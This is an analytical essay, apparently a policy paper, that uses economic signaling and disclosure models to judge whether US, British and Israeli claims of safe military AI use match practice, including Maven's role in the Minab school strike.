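A second audience can also destroy honest communication, an effect Farrell and Gibbons call subversion. Suppose a drone confuses ambulances with army trucks at night. The government has good reason to warn an ally whose troops will fight nearby, but a public warning would also reach a rival, which could paint its trucks to look like ambulances. The government therefore warns the ally privately and says nothing useful in public. Farrell and Gibbons similarly suggest that publishing every statement in a diplomatic negotiation might leave "only vacuous posturing".

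Mutual discipline also requires the two messages to conflict, and governments often avoid the conflict by promising both oversight and speed, as the White House did in NSPM-11. An ally can focus on the oversight and a rival on the speed. If each believes what it prefers to hear, the government does not have to choose between them, and its statement reveals little about the program.

### Why silence does not expose the careless

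If safety claims are easy to make, listeners might learn more from what governments don't publish. In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each explained why buyers can take a seller's silence about a product as a sign of poor quality.

Suppose four armies test similar drones, which correctly identify 95, 85, 70 and 50 percent of their targets. Each army can publish its verified score or say nothing. If all four stayed silent, outsiders would assume each had scored the average, 75 percent. The armies that scored 95 and 85 look better if they publish, so they do. Outsiders now assume that a silent army scored 60, the average of the remaining two, so the army that scored 70 publishes as well. Only the army that scored 50 stays silent, and outsiders can infer that it scored lowest. Economists call this process unraveling.

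Unraveling stops early if publishing harms whoever publishes. Lyon and Maxwell (2011), in *Greenwash*, credit this point to Robert Verrecchia's 1983 work. For an army, the main harm is that its results would help an enemy. Suppose that harm is as bad for each army as losing 15 points from its score. The top two armies still publish, but the army that scored 70 does not, because publishing would leave it with the equivalent of 55, while outsiders will assume 60 if it stays silent. If the harm is worth 30 points, even the best army stays silent, and outsiders cannot tell it from the worst.

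In 1985, Ronald Dye identified another obstacle, which is that outsiders may not know whether a silent party has anything to disclose. An army may report no test score because it never ran the test. The Pentagon has a weaker claim to this excuse than most militaries, because its own directive requires realistic tests. But it can still cite secrecy, so its refusal to discuss its reviews is only weak evidence of carelessness.

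Unraveling also requires that outsiders can verify the scores. If armies could invent their results, the army that scored 50 would publish 95. That score would then be just another safety claim, worth making whenever R exceeded pL.

A government with two audiences may have a further reason to stay silent. Farrell and Gibbons describe a boss with two candidates for one promotion. Each candidate will stay if she thinks she has a fair chance, so the boss keeps both by not revealing who will be promoted. A government could likewise do best by saying nothing if its ally already assumes it is careful and its rival already assumes it is fast.

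### Selective disclosure and the threat of an audit

A government can also publish its good results and withhold the bad ones. Companies do this with their environmental records. Lyon and Maxwell define greenwash as disclosing good news about a company's performance without fully disclosing the bad, so that the company has a better image than it deserves. They quote a report on Royal Caribbean, a cruise line that advertised advanced wastewater treatment when only 3 of its 26 ships had it. Marquis and Toffel (2012) describe in *When Do Firms Greenwash?* how the practice makes a company look transparent while hiding its true performance.

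In Lyon and Maxwell's model, a company has two projects that may each succeed or fail, and its manager may or may not know the results. The manager can't lie but can withhold a result. If the company reports one success and nothing else, an activist may investigate and punish it for hiding a known failure. The company weighs the expected penalty (pL in the symbols used here) against the most it could gain by hiding the failure (R). With pL at 4 and R at 10, the ratio pL/R is 0.4, which is low enough for some companies to greenwash. No company does so when the ratio is 1 or more. With R at 10 and L at 40, the ratio reaches 1 at p = 0.25, the same threshold as before.

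The interesting case is a company that knows it has had one success and one failure. An army could be in the same position if its drone recognized tanks well but often mistook civilian trucks for military ones. When the expected penalty is fairly low, what the company does depends on its reputation:

- **A poor reputation:** it publishes both results. Outsiders already expected failures, so admitting one costs little, and the success is welcome news.
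- **A middling reputation:** it publishes only the success. It gains a good deal from the good news and would lose a good deal from the bad, so it takes the risk.
- **A very good reputation:** it publishes nothing. Outsiders already assumed it would succeed, so reporting a success isn't worth the risk of an investigation.

In this model, a stronger threat of audit always reduces greenwash but does not always produce more information. Some companies that used to publish only their successes start publishing everything, while others "clam up". Those that clam up tend to have good prospects but incomplete knowledge of their own results. When the penalty is high enough to stop all greenwash, companies go silent about a mixed record if their success rate is above 1/(2 − θ), where θ is the chance that the manager knows how a given project turned out. That threshold is 67 percent if θ is 0.5 and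 91 percent if θ is 0.9. Audits therefore work better on organizations that keep good track of their own failures.

There is some evidence that scrutiny makes companies say more. Lyon and Maxwell cite a study which found that, after the 1989 *Exxon Valdez* oil spill off Alaska, the major oil companies on average doubled the space they gave to environmental issues in their annual reports. But activists may punish companies for talking. BP, which promoted its efforts against global warming, was denounced at a 2002 summit, while Exxon, a vocal skeptic about climate change, attracted less attention.

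The model fits military AI imperfectly. Lyon and Maxwell assume that outsiders can verify whatever a company publishes, but they usually can't verify an army's test results. The activist in the model also punishes a company only for hiding failures, whereas an ally would be angry about a drone strike on its own troops whatever the government had published. The result is still a reason not to assume that silence means carelessness. If the Pentagon said less about safety after Congress began asking for more reports, it might be protecting a good reputation.

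### States that do not know their own record

The model assumed that a careless state knows it is careless. A defense ministry may not know, because it has hundreds of programs and its information comes from people who want those programs to continue. Suppose a minister thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the country's testing is poor. Even if poor testing were certain to be exposed, the expected loss would be 20 percent of 40, or 8, which is less than the gain of 10. The minister would therefore make the claim in good faith whatever the value of p, and only a larger penalty or better internal information could prevent it.

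An organization may not want better information about its own performance, though. In Lyon and Maxwell's model, a company gains nothing from a system that tracks its environmental effects. If the system finds a failure, the company can no longer plausibly claim ignorance, and outsiders treat its silence with more suspicion. They note that real tracking systems have other benefits, such as better internal control. An army has an even stronger reason to find its weapons' faults, since its own soldiers may die from them, but that reason is weaker for faults that mainly endanger foreign civilians.

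### Penalties that fall on successors

The model also treated the state as one actor that receives both the reward R and the loss L. In practice, an official may receive the reward this year and leave office before anyone discovers the truth. Suppose the chance of eventual exposure is 0.5. The country's expected loss is then 20, twice the gain, so overclaiming hurts the country on balance. But if only one exposure in five happens while the official is still in office, the official's expected loss is 4, less than the gain, so the claim looks worthwhile to the official.

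A change of government can also raise p, because new leaders may enjoy revealing that their predecessors exaggerated. But they have a reason to keep quiet, because foreign governments may blame the country instead of its former leaders.

Yoder quotes Fearon's observation that "leaders and circumstances change over time", which makes it hard for a leader to bind the country far into the future. Patell and Guest call a related difficulty the "type shift" problem. Most signaling models assume that a state's character is fixed, but it can change when new people take over or existing leaders change their minds, so even an excellent signal goes out of date. Suppose a rival was 86 percent confident that a state was careful, and then an election brought in a new government. If there is a 30 percent chance that the new government will rebuild the program, and in that case it is as likely to be careless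 as careful, the rival's confidence should drop to about 75 percent before the new government has said or done anything.

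## American claims compared with American practice

The United States changed administrations in January 2025, and the two administrations may differ in how careful they are with military AI. The evidence about procedure covers both, but most of the evidence about outcomes comes from the second, because American forces reportedly first used AI to select targets on a large scale in the 2026 war with Iran.

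### Has anyone used the senior review?

The clearest public answer dates from 2019, when a Pentagon spokesperson said that "no weapon has been required to undergo the Senior Review", according to Breaking Defense's *DoD’s clarified AI policy flashes ‘green light’ for robotic weapons*. This is fairly strong evidence because the statement was specific, insiders could have contradicted it, and it was unflattering to the department, since it meant that the directive's most impressive safeguard had gone unused for more than six years. The statement is also consistent with CSIS's 2022 finding that no part of the department had tried to use the review.

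But the word "required" is ambiguous. Breaking Defense saw two possible explanations. Either no program had combined enough autonomy with the power to kill, or the deputy secretary had waived the review for any program that did. The statement does not rule out the second, which would be much worse for the department's reputation.

Officials became less forthcoming after they revised the directive in January 2023. By the end of that month, the Pentagon had told the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots that it could not comment on specific weapons, even when the group asked about the past. In the summer Michael Horowitz told DefenseScoop that "lots of conversations" were going on about different systems, but he would not discuss any of them. In August a senior official whom DefenseScoop did not name said "We have started that process" and that the department was putting the rigor of the new version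 into practice, but would not go further because the details were classified. In November a spokeswoman would not say whether the Pentagon was formally assessing any fully autonomous lethal weapon (Bajak, 2023, *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy*).

Only one of these officials, who spoke in August, claimed that the procedure was operating. The claim is weak evidence because the official was anonymous and worked for the department, and because "started that process" could mean that a weapon had entered the review or only that the new working group had begun to meet.

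If officials say "none" when no weapon has entered the review and refuse to comment otherwise, a refusal implies that one has. The change between 2019 and 2023 therefore makes it somewhat more likely that a weapon had entered the review, or was about to. But the department may have adopted a rule of never answering, in which case its silence is not evidence either way.

In 2019, the department disclosed the total number of reviews, which was then zero. Secrecy about particular weapons is easy to justify, but withholding the total is harder to justify because an enemy would learn very little from it.

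### Innocent and damaging explanations

A review that nobody is publicly known to have used could have several explanations, and different records would confirm or refute each of them.

| What may have happened | Innocent or damaging? | Records that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| No service developed a weapon that needed the review | Innocent | A list of autonomous programs and their stages of development |
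| Services kept their autonomous weapons in laboratories and field experiments | Innocent, unless an "experiment" included use in operations | Dates of formal development and first operational use |
| Program managers did not know how to apply for the review | Mixed: nobody evaded the procedure, but it did not work | Requests for advice |
| Services classed their weapons as semi-autonomous or exempt | Innocent if they were right, damaging if they were wrong | The written record of each decision |
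| The deputy secretary granted waivers | Permitted, but damaging to any claim that senior officials check these weapons | Waivers and the notices to Congress |
| Officials reviewed weapons in secret | Innocent, but possible only after the 2019 statement | Approvals and refusals |

For the years before 2023, the innocent explanations have the most support. Breaking Defense reports that even the most advanced autonomous programs were still experimental in early 2023, including the Air Force's drones meant to fly alongside crewed jets and the Navy's Sea Hunter and Overlord unmanned ships. Horowitz confirmed that the directive does not cover work at that stage. The article raises waivers as a possibility but gives no example.

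Confusion may also have played a part. Paul Scharre, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, told Breaking Defense that the old directive required a review without explaining how to get one, so a program manager might not know whom to talk to. If so, the United States spent ten years citing a procedure that its staff would have struggled to carry out. The flow chart and working group of 2023 were meant to solve that problem.

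These explanations have become less plausible over time. In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks launched Replicator, a program to field thousands of cheap drones within two years. She said its systems were "not synonymous" with autonomous weapons, a claim about classification that outsiders could not check. The Pentagon is now building a command for unmanned weapons, and Vincent reports that it plans to choose a commander by January 7, 2027. The more such weapons the military buys, the less likely that none of them needs the review. If there have still been no reviews, the main thing to investigate is how the services classify their weapons.

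### The office that checks the tests

The directive also relies on realistic testing, and the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation is the official best placed to tell a service that its tests were too easy. In a May 2025 memo, Hegseth ordered the director's office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior executive, about half its previous staff. He justified the cut by saying that some of the office's work was redundant. The Pentagon's fiscal 2027 budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

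These cuts are good evidence that independent overseers have less capacity, but poor evidence that the tests themselves have become worse. The military services run most of their own trials and could keep running them well with fewer people watching. With half the staff, however, the overseers can give each program only about half as much attention, unless they drop some programs altogether. An official who says that American weapons undergo rigorous testing may still be right, but fewer independent people can now confirm it.

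The budget cut is only a request, and Congress may refuse it. Arms Control Today reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defense act would add to the same office's duties by making it responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work as expected in realistic conditions against enemies who adapt. If Congress accepted both the draft and the request, the office would have to do more work with a third of the money.

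Public information about individual tests is scarce and hard to interpret. For example, Tech Policy Press mentions a recent Navy test at sea in which a rogue drone caused a tugboat to capsize. The failure was dangerous, but tests are meant to find failures. The incident would count against the Navy mainly if engineers had ignored earlier warnings, or if the Navy fielded the drone without fixing the fault.

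### An audit of civilian protection

The best audit evidence concerns a related program, the action plan the Pentagon adopted in 2022 to reduce harm to civilians in all its operations, with or without AI. According to Michigan Public (2026), specialists in the military's regional commands helped planners confirm that targets were military and drew up "no strike" lists that included schools. When software recommends a wrong target, these specialists are among the people who might notice.

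The Pentagon's inspector general published its *Evaluation of the DoW's Implementation of the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response* in May 2026. Just Security's *Congress Can Act Now on U.S. DoD Inspector’s Report* is the fullest summary. The evaluators at first judged that the department would meet the civilian harm plan's objectives due by September 2025. By mid-2025 they had changed their rating of most of these objectives to "at risk", because many offices had stopped work, the steering committee no longer met and the commands had "largely divested" their specialists. They concluded that the department "did not fully implement any" of the plan's objectives by the end of fiscal 2025.

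The staffing figures come mostly from former officials and an advocacy group, but they are consistent. The Pentagon had hired more than 160 people for this work by the end of 2024, and about a tenth of them remained after the cuts. Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, went from about ten specialists to one. ProPublica reported that the command refilled "a handful" of the posts to help with the Iran campaign.

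Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy, disputed the finding that the department was breaking the law. He argued that it had appointed a senior civilian responsible for the policy and that its civilian protection center still had full-time staff. The Inspector General replied that filling these positions was not enough, because the law requires the official to oversee compliance and the center to perform specific tasks. Colby also said the policy needed to reflect the current leadership's priorities.

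The inspector general's report is the strongest evidence on American procedure, because it comes from inside the department and draws on access that outsiders lack. Critics doubt the office's independence because President Trump dismissed the previous inspector general, and a former official told The Intercept (2026) that the report was a "whitewash" that played down the damage. If the critics are right, the evaluators were inclined to be lenient, which makes their harsh findings more believable.

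The case also shows decoupling more clearly than anything in the history of the senior review. The written policy on civilian harm remained in force, unchanged, throughout. A foreign diplomat who read it in late 2025 could not have guessed that most of the people who carried it out had gone. This does not show that the Pentagon neglected its AI tests in the same way, because the evaluators did not examine those tests and different offices are responsible for them.

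### What AI did in the Iran campaign

The Pentagon has spoken openly and proudly about using AI in the war on Iran. Cameron Stanley, its chief digital and AI officer, said at a conference in March 2026 that Maven combined radar signals, satellite and drone images and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield. Maven also identified the unit best placed to strike a target and proposed how to attack it, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

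Two months later, Stanley (2026) told the House Armed Services Committee in written testimony that the campaign was validating the department's AI strategy "in real time". He cited four times as many users, an eightfold rise in daily AI data consumption and faster coordination of targeting. These figures are probably reliable, because the department can count its own users. But they measure use and speed, not the quality of targeting decisions.

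Speed also complicates any claim that AI makes war safer. Suppose that AI halves the share of strikes that hit the wrong target, from 2 percent to 1 percent, but lets an army make 4,000 strikes in a month instead of 1,000. The number of wrong strikes would rise from 20 to 40, but an official could still truthfully say that the error rate had halved.

The Decoder reports that Anthropic's Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. One team checking them all in 24 hours would have had less than 90 seconds for each, while ten teams working in parallel would have had about 14 minutes. People may also have checked many of the sites before the war began. It is fair to ask how much human judgment was involved given the number of suggestions, but answering that requires knowing how many people reviewed them and how long they spent.

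### The strike on the Minab school

On February 28, the first day of the war, two cruise missiles hit a primary school in the town of Minab. A UN fact-finding mission reported 157 deaths, including 123 children, and found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Other death tolls are higher.

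The United States was almost certainly responsible for the incident. Human Rights Watch (2026) cites a New York Times report that a US military inquiry had provisionally found the United States responsible by March 11. The United States had still not officially acknowledged responsibility in late September, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), although Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, had testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack.

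The cause is less certain. Bad data, poor human checking and an AI failure could each have contributed, and the evidence is better for some of these than for others.

Bad data is the best-supported explanation, since reports based on several sets of sources agree on it. American databases still listed the site as a military facility. Officers at Central Command worked out the coordinates using outdated information from the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to a preliminary finding relayed by Futurism. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that an analyst flagged changes at the site in 2019. Nobody acted on the note, partly because the systems involved did not share information.

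Poor checking is also likely. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites military experts who say that people normally recheck each target in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they notice anything odd, they can ask for software to compare new satellite images with old ones. At Minab, this comparison would have shown new walls and a separate entrance, but the experts did not know whether anyone had requested it. The school also appeared in Iranian business listings. EconoTimes, summarizing a Bloomberg investigation, reports that civilian-harm specialists never assessed the site and that Bloomberg linked their absence partly to the staff cuts.

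**A failure of AI** is the most disputed cause. In March, Albergotti's sources blamed human analysts. They said the military used AI mainly to find unknown or moving targets, whereas the Minab compound had probably been on a list of fixed targets that analysts had built up over decades. But in October, EconoTimes reported that people involved in the internal review had told Bloomberg that Maven included the school among the sites it recommended for the first day. They also said some Central Command staff had trusted its recommendations too much.

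Both groups of sources were anonymous, but the later group was apparently closer to the inquiry, so its account deserves more weight. The two accounts are also partly compatible, since analysts could have put the compound on the list years earlier and Maven could then have picked it out for the first day. In that case, the software repeated the analysts' mistake as a new recommendation, which busy people may have taken as confirmation that the target was sound.

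Whether that was a failure of AI depends on what Maven was meant to do. It may have worked as its engineers intended if it was meant to rank the targets in an official database. But if users relied on it to confirm that a target was still military, either the system or their training was unfit for that use. If the Pentagon followed its own principle of reliability, the test plans would show which use it intended for Maven.

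The Yeshiva World, also relying on Bloomberg, reports that Central Command, the Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the software after the strike. It can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. The military presumably added these functions because the earlier version lacked them or performed them badly. The changes also support Albergotti's view that AI could have prevented the disaster, since a simple internet search might have found the school.

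### The Pentagon's account

Pentagon officials say that Maven does not select or remove targets by itself and that human commanders decide on every strike. They also say that Maven cannot correct outdated entries in the military's authoritative databases. No public account of the Minab strike contradicts these statements. Even Bloomberg's sources described Maven as informing a decision that people made.

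According to Futurism, officials also told The New York Times that the strike was ultimately "human error", whatever the investigation found about AI. This is reasonable as a statement about responsibility, because commanders should not be able to blame software for an attack they approved. But it is not evidence that the software is safe, because if a person approves every strike and every bad strike is therefore human error, no strike could count against the AI.

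Other defenses of the process are weak. General Alexus Grynkewich told Congress on March 12 that the military had "a number of safeguards in the system", as quoted in Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, but he led European Command, not the command fighting Iran. In October David Petraeus, a retired general, said he believed that a human had made the final call, but this was his own assessment, and few people had disputed that a human made the decision.

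Witnesses at the September 16 hearing in Washington told members of Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control, Oliverio reports. They were probably the witnesses listed in the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, an undated hearing notice. It names people from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment and other outside organizations, and nobody from the Pentagon. Their testimony is useful as an argument about risk, but they were not in a position to know how long anyone at Central Command looked at the school.

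The military began an independent investigation of the Iran school strike in March and interviewed service members involved, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Lawmakers publicly demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). By October 23 the Pentagon had neither released them nor announced a release date. Senior officials planned to wait until after the November midterm elections, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by EconoTimes.

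If that report is right, officials delayed bad news for reputational reasons, as the overstatement hypothesis would predict. But the audience was American voters, and a government would want to hide the bombing of a school whether or not AI had helped choose the target. The delay is therefore better evidence about how the Pentagon handles embarrassment in general than about its claims for AI.

### Counting the other mistakes

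One strike can't establish an error rate, so the number of other mistaken strikes matters. At a hearing, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand asked Cooper whether Central Command had looked into public reports of nearly 40 strikes on hospitals and schools in Iran. He said it had not, although department policy required it to. Five days later he told a House committee that he and his team had spent the weekend assessing the reports, and that only the Minab school matched an American strike.

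Cooper may be right, because Israel was also bombing Iran and some of the reports may have been false. But a few days is little time to investigate dozens of incidents in an enemy country, and Just Security argues that the result contradicts both civil society reporting and the department's own procedures for assessing harm. The Intercept adds that the military had stopped funding a database that could have helped to check such reports. Estimates of how many schools and hospitals American forces hit range from one to several dozen, and any estimate of the error rate would vary by the same factor.

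Even a complete list of mistakes would not show how many involved AI. Asked about reported AI-enabled strikes that had killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, the Pentagon answered that it could not determine whether AI had played a part, according to Tech Policy Press. This is a brief, second-hand report in a critical commentary, so it deserves caution. If it is accurate, it is a serious problem for the Pentagon's principle of traceability, because neither the military nor anyone else can calculate how often its AI is wrong without knowing which strikes involved AI.

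In June 2026 Representative Yassamin Ansari proposed *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Ansari, 2026), which would require the Pentagon to report to Congress on the use of AI in planning, targeting, carrying out and evaluating strikes in the Iran campaign between February 28 and June 10. Such a report could compare strikes that used AI with strikes that did not, which would be far more informative than another inquiry into a single disaster.

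### Compliance that outsiders cannot see

The Pentagon could be following its rules carefully and still leave almost the same public record. Three officials could have approved or rejected several autonomous weapons in classified meetings. The services could have recorded sound reasons for every exemption, run demanding tests and retested after each software change. Congress could have received every report and notice required by law. Neither the directive nor the lack of public evidence therefore shows whether the Pentagon is careful or neglectful.

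Good human judgment is just as hard to see. When an analyst finds that a site recommended by Maven is a clinic and removes it from the list, there is no strike for reporters to write about. The most useful figure would be the share of recommendations that people rejected, along with their reasons. The claim that humans make the decisions would look much stronger if reviewers had rejected 150 of the 1,000 suggestions on the first day. A total of only two rejections would mean either that the software was excellent or that hardly anyone was checking its suggestions.

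In June, an official told NOTUS that a human operator "has always been in the loop". This may well be literally true of the Minab strike, but most people who hear it will imagine somebody checking that the building is not a school, and at Minab any such check failed. The claim was therefore an overstatement, whether or not the official realized it. The strike is not evidence that the Pentagon broke Directive 3000.09, since the directive may not cover advisory software such as Maven.

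The record also undermines the American claim at the United Nations in October 2025 to set the "gold standard" for responsible military use of AI. In the fiscal year that had just ended, the Pentagon completed none of the objectives in its plan for protecting civilians, according to the Inspector General. The diplomats may not have known that, because the report came out seven months later, but the Pentagon's leaders knew that the department had cut the staff. Still, the claim is about how the United States compares with other military powers, and it could have dismissed nine-tenths of its civilian-harm specialists and remained more careful than they were.

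## Claims and practice in Britain, Israel, China and Russia

The American claim to set a "gold standard" is a comparison, so testing it requires evidence about other armed forces. The sources differ by country. The British defence ministry publishes its own rules and the minutes of its ethics panel. Israeli officers have talked to reporters. Ukrainian specialists take apart Russian drones that come down in Ukraine, and much of what outsiders know about China comes from Chinese journals.

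### Britain

Britain made its main claims in the Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (June 2022). The ministry made a safety claim when it promised "context-appropriate human involvement" in any weapon that identifies, selects and attacks targets. It also made a restraint claim, stating that Britain "does not possess fully autonomous weapon systems and has no intention of developing them".

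The ministry wrote that it wanted people to believe this because its forces must be ethical, and look ethical, to keep the trust of citizens, allies and partners, and that it could otherwise lose public consent. It also hoped to set an example for other countries. The ministry therefore acknowledged a reputational incentive, although a ministry that was careful would also want to look careful. According to Hansard, the official parliamentary record, the government told Parliament in the same month that the policy set out a "robust controls framework" for all military AI, which it said would reassure the public and Britain's partners.

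Britain's claim of restraint on "fully autonomous" weapons covers less than it seems to. The Ministry of Defence uses the term to mean weapons without context-appropriate human involvement, and that involvement can consist of setting a weapon's limits in advance. The ministry gives the example of a ship that may need defences able to detect hypersonic missiles and fire faster than a person could react. The Pentagon would call such a system an autonomous weapon. A foreign official who knew only the American definitions could wrongly conclude that Britain had renounced such defences.

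A House of Lords committee examined these claims in 2023. It heard 35 witnesses and received nearly 70 written submissions, including one from the campaign group Drone Wars UK, which published *Proceed with caution* (2023). The committee concluded that the ministry's aspiration "has not lived up to reality", in an announcement carried by wired-gov as *Government warned to proceed with caution on AI in autonomous weapons*. The ministry had also described transparency and challenge as central to its approach, but the committee had not yet found this to be true.

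The UK Ministry of Defence's *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee* (2024) rejects the Lords' request to adopt a definition of fully autonomous weapons close to the American one. It argues that campaigners treat any official definition as the starting point for a ban, and that a ban could cover systems that could act autonomously but never do in practice. This is a sensible concern for a government that opposes a ban. But it means that Britain denies having a kind of weapon that it declines to define precisely, so the denial would be hard to disprove.

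On transparency, the ministry accepted that it had "more to do" and in the next sentence called Britain "a leading nation". Both statements have some support. The ministry published the minutes of its ethics panel, as it had promised. But it did not provide the annual figures for AI spending that the Lords wanted, because AI is mixed into larger programmes. The Lords also asked for proof that Britain has an effective system for the legal review of weapons that keep learning after deployment. The ministry described the system and mentioned private briefings, but gave no example of a weapon it had reviewed this way.

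The ethics panel is less reassuring than its name suggests. In 2022 the ministry disclosed, in a brief annex, that the panel had played no part in its policy on lethal autonomous weapons or on AI safety. When the Lords asked for a wider remit two years later, the ministry answered that the panel's terms of reference already covered these subjects. Both statements can be true if the panel was allowed to discuss autonomous weapons but had not been asked to.

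#### The rules on dependable AI

Britain's detailed rules for military AI came more than two years after its 2022 policy. The public version is the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936. It covers every military use of AI, from office software to weapons, including the advisory software that US Directive 3000.09 leaves out.

Under JSP 936, a team must assess the ethical risks of its project at the start and again after any important change. The risk rating determines who must approve the project. For minor and moderate risks, approval stays within the organisation concerned, such as the Army. Major risks go to a committee for the whole of defence, and severe or critical ones go to the ministry's second most senior civil servant or, exceptionally, to ministers. Each organisation appoints a senior officer for responsible AI and sends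 the ministry an annual statement, which it must be able to back up with auditable evidence. If a system in use behaves outside acceptable bounds, the organisation must withdraw it until somebody at the right level has reviewed it.

The weak point is that teams rate the risk that would remain if all their safeguards were "in place and working as intended". For example, the risk from Army software that recommends targets might be severe without safeguards. If the team expects its operators to catch nearly all the mistakes, it can rate the remaining risk as moderate, and the Army can approve its own project. The more a team trusts its safeguards, the fewer outsiders examine them. The strike on the Minab school showed that such trust can be badly misplaced.

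In a cover note, the ministry called the rules "the aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools were still in development. Organisations that could not yet comply were to understand the risk and plan how to comply. The government had described a "robust controls framework" in 2022, and anyone who heard that would probably have assumed the tools already existed. The description had some basis, because Britain already had legal reviews and safety regulations that applied to all weapons. The overstatement was fairly mild, and outsiders can identify it only because the ministry published the cover note.

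The toolkit teams use to assess ethical risk is not public, according to *Supporting Resources*, a web page for users of a related set of training cards. Outsiders therefore cannot see the criteria for rating a risk as severe, though they can see which officials approve severe risks.

#### How far the British have carried out their rules

The best evidence on procedure is the UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), a summary of the first annual statements. The ministry wrote that JSP 936 had "positioned the MOD as a leader" in responsible AI, but two pages later described the policy's implementation as "at a formative stage". Every organisation reported a shortage of qualified staff, though over half had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics. The ministry's equipment-buying arm was more careful about claiming leadership. It wrote that it could "rightly claim" to be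 a world-leading organisation in AI if it managed to buy, check and integrate AI responsibly, which it called a considerable challenge.

This is a self-assessment and the ministry chose what to publish, which makes the unflattering parts more believable. The summary does not give the number of systems assessed, approved, rejected or withdrawn, and the senior officers who wrote the statements do not test or certify systems. It is useful in showing that the organisations have appointed people and set up committees, but it does not show whether those people have ever stopped a system.

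Outside researchers have found similar problems. According to CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era*, JSP 936 requires teams to monitor a system's performance "at an appropriate rate" and check it again after changes, but the ministry has yet to turn these duties into concrete contract terms. PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive* reports that Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow found eight areas in which the rules are hard to apply, including managing evidence and the way people work with AI.

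The ethics panel's minutes suggest that officials knew about these problems and discussed them. The UK Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes* (2024) record members warning that risk assessments must not become a "tick-box exercise". Members also discussed what should happen when a war creates an urgent need for an AI system, and called it "questionable" to trade reliability for speed. The ministry's *Minutes of 11th EAP meeting* (2025) record that by December 2025, three and a half years after the principles were published, panel members were suggesting that the ministry use case studies to show how it had applied them.

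British officials also boast about speed. The Army's Asgard system uses AI to identify and rank targets and suggest weapons. Drone Wars UK's *Drone footage shows ‘manifestly unlawful’ US strike on civilians* quotes General Sir Roly Walker, the head of the Army, as saying that it had cut a process of hours or days to "seconds or minutes". Walker was on the ethics panel in 2022. A person is still in the loop, but according to a newspaper report that Drone Wars UK cites, Asgard could technically run without one, and insiders did not rule that out if ethical and legal considerations changed.

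The ministry's claims of progress may be exaggerated too. The House of Commons Defence Committee's *Developing AI capacity and expertise in UK defence* (2025) found "a gap between the department's rhetoric and the reality", but this referred to how quickly the ministry was adopting AI. The committee deliberately left safety to the House of Lords. Parliament has therefore found the ministry overstating both its progress and its openness. A general habit of official optimism would explain this at least as well as a special incentive to exaggerate safety.

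There is almost no public evidence on outcomes, and the Ministry of Defence may not have much either. Its own review found that Britain's systems for tracking and investigating harm to civilians were missing, disused or unsuited to modern war, according to Airwars' *The UK Ministry of Defence admits it lacks tools to track* (2026). *Autonomous military targeting* (Overton, 2026) connects this failure to Britain's plans for AI targeting. If AI contributed to a British strike that killed civilians, the ministry might never find out, and could then sincerely say that it knew of no such case.

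The ministry published a summary of that review and recommended new procedures, so it has not denied the problem. The government's broader claim has not changed. According to UK Parliament's *Armed Conflict* (2026), a Foreign Office minister was asked in October 2026 how Britain was working with other countries to regulate military AI. The minister answered that Britain "continues to promote safe, legal and ethical" development and use, and cited its support for a UN resolution, the REAIM summits and NATO's work. This was a fair answer to a question about diplomacy, but it included no evidence about British weapons.

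### Israel

The Israeli military has made different claims to different audiences. In November 2023, early in the war in Gaza, it described on its website a "target factory" that used an AI system called the Gospel to produce targets quickly. Five months later, when foreign reporters asked about another system, Lavender, it stressed caution, telling The Guardian that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the definitions in international law and in the military's own rules.

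The reporters asked because of an investigation that Yuval Abraham published in April 2024 in two Israeli outlets, +972 Magazine and Local Call. Abraham interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked with AI targeting. They said Lavender rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to be militants, and at one point marked as many as 37,000. According to the officers, the army checked a sample of several hundred names, found Lavender was right about 90 percent of the time, and then let staff adopt its lists without examining the underlying intelligence. One officer recalled spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

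If the 90 percent figure held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were not militants. At 20 seconds a name, a figure one officer recalled, a single officer could have gone through the list in about 206 hours. Neither calculation shows how many people the military attacked by mistake, because being on the list did not mean being attacked.

The military denied the central allegation. It said it does not use AI to identify militants or predict whether a person is one, and that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it may attack. But in February 2023 a colonel in its signals intelligence unit had told an audience at Tel Aviv University about software that ranked people by their similarity to known militants. He said the military had used it in Gaza in 2021, and that intelligence officers made the final decisions. His remarks, which the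 Guardian published a week after the Lavender story, make the denial hard to accept at face value, unless the military meant only that the software does not make the final decision.

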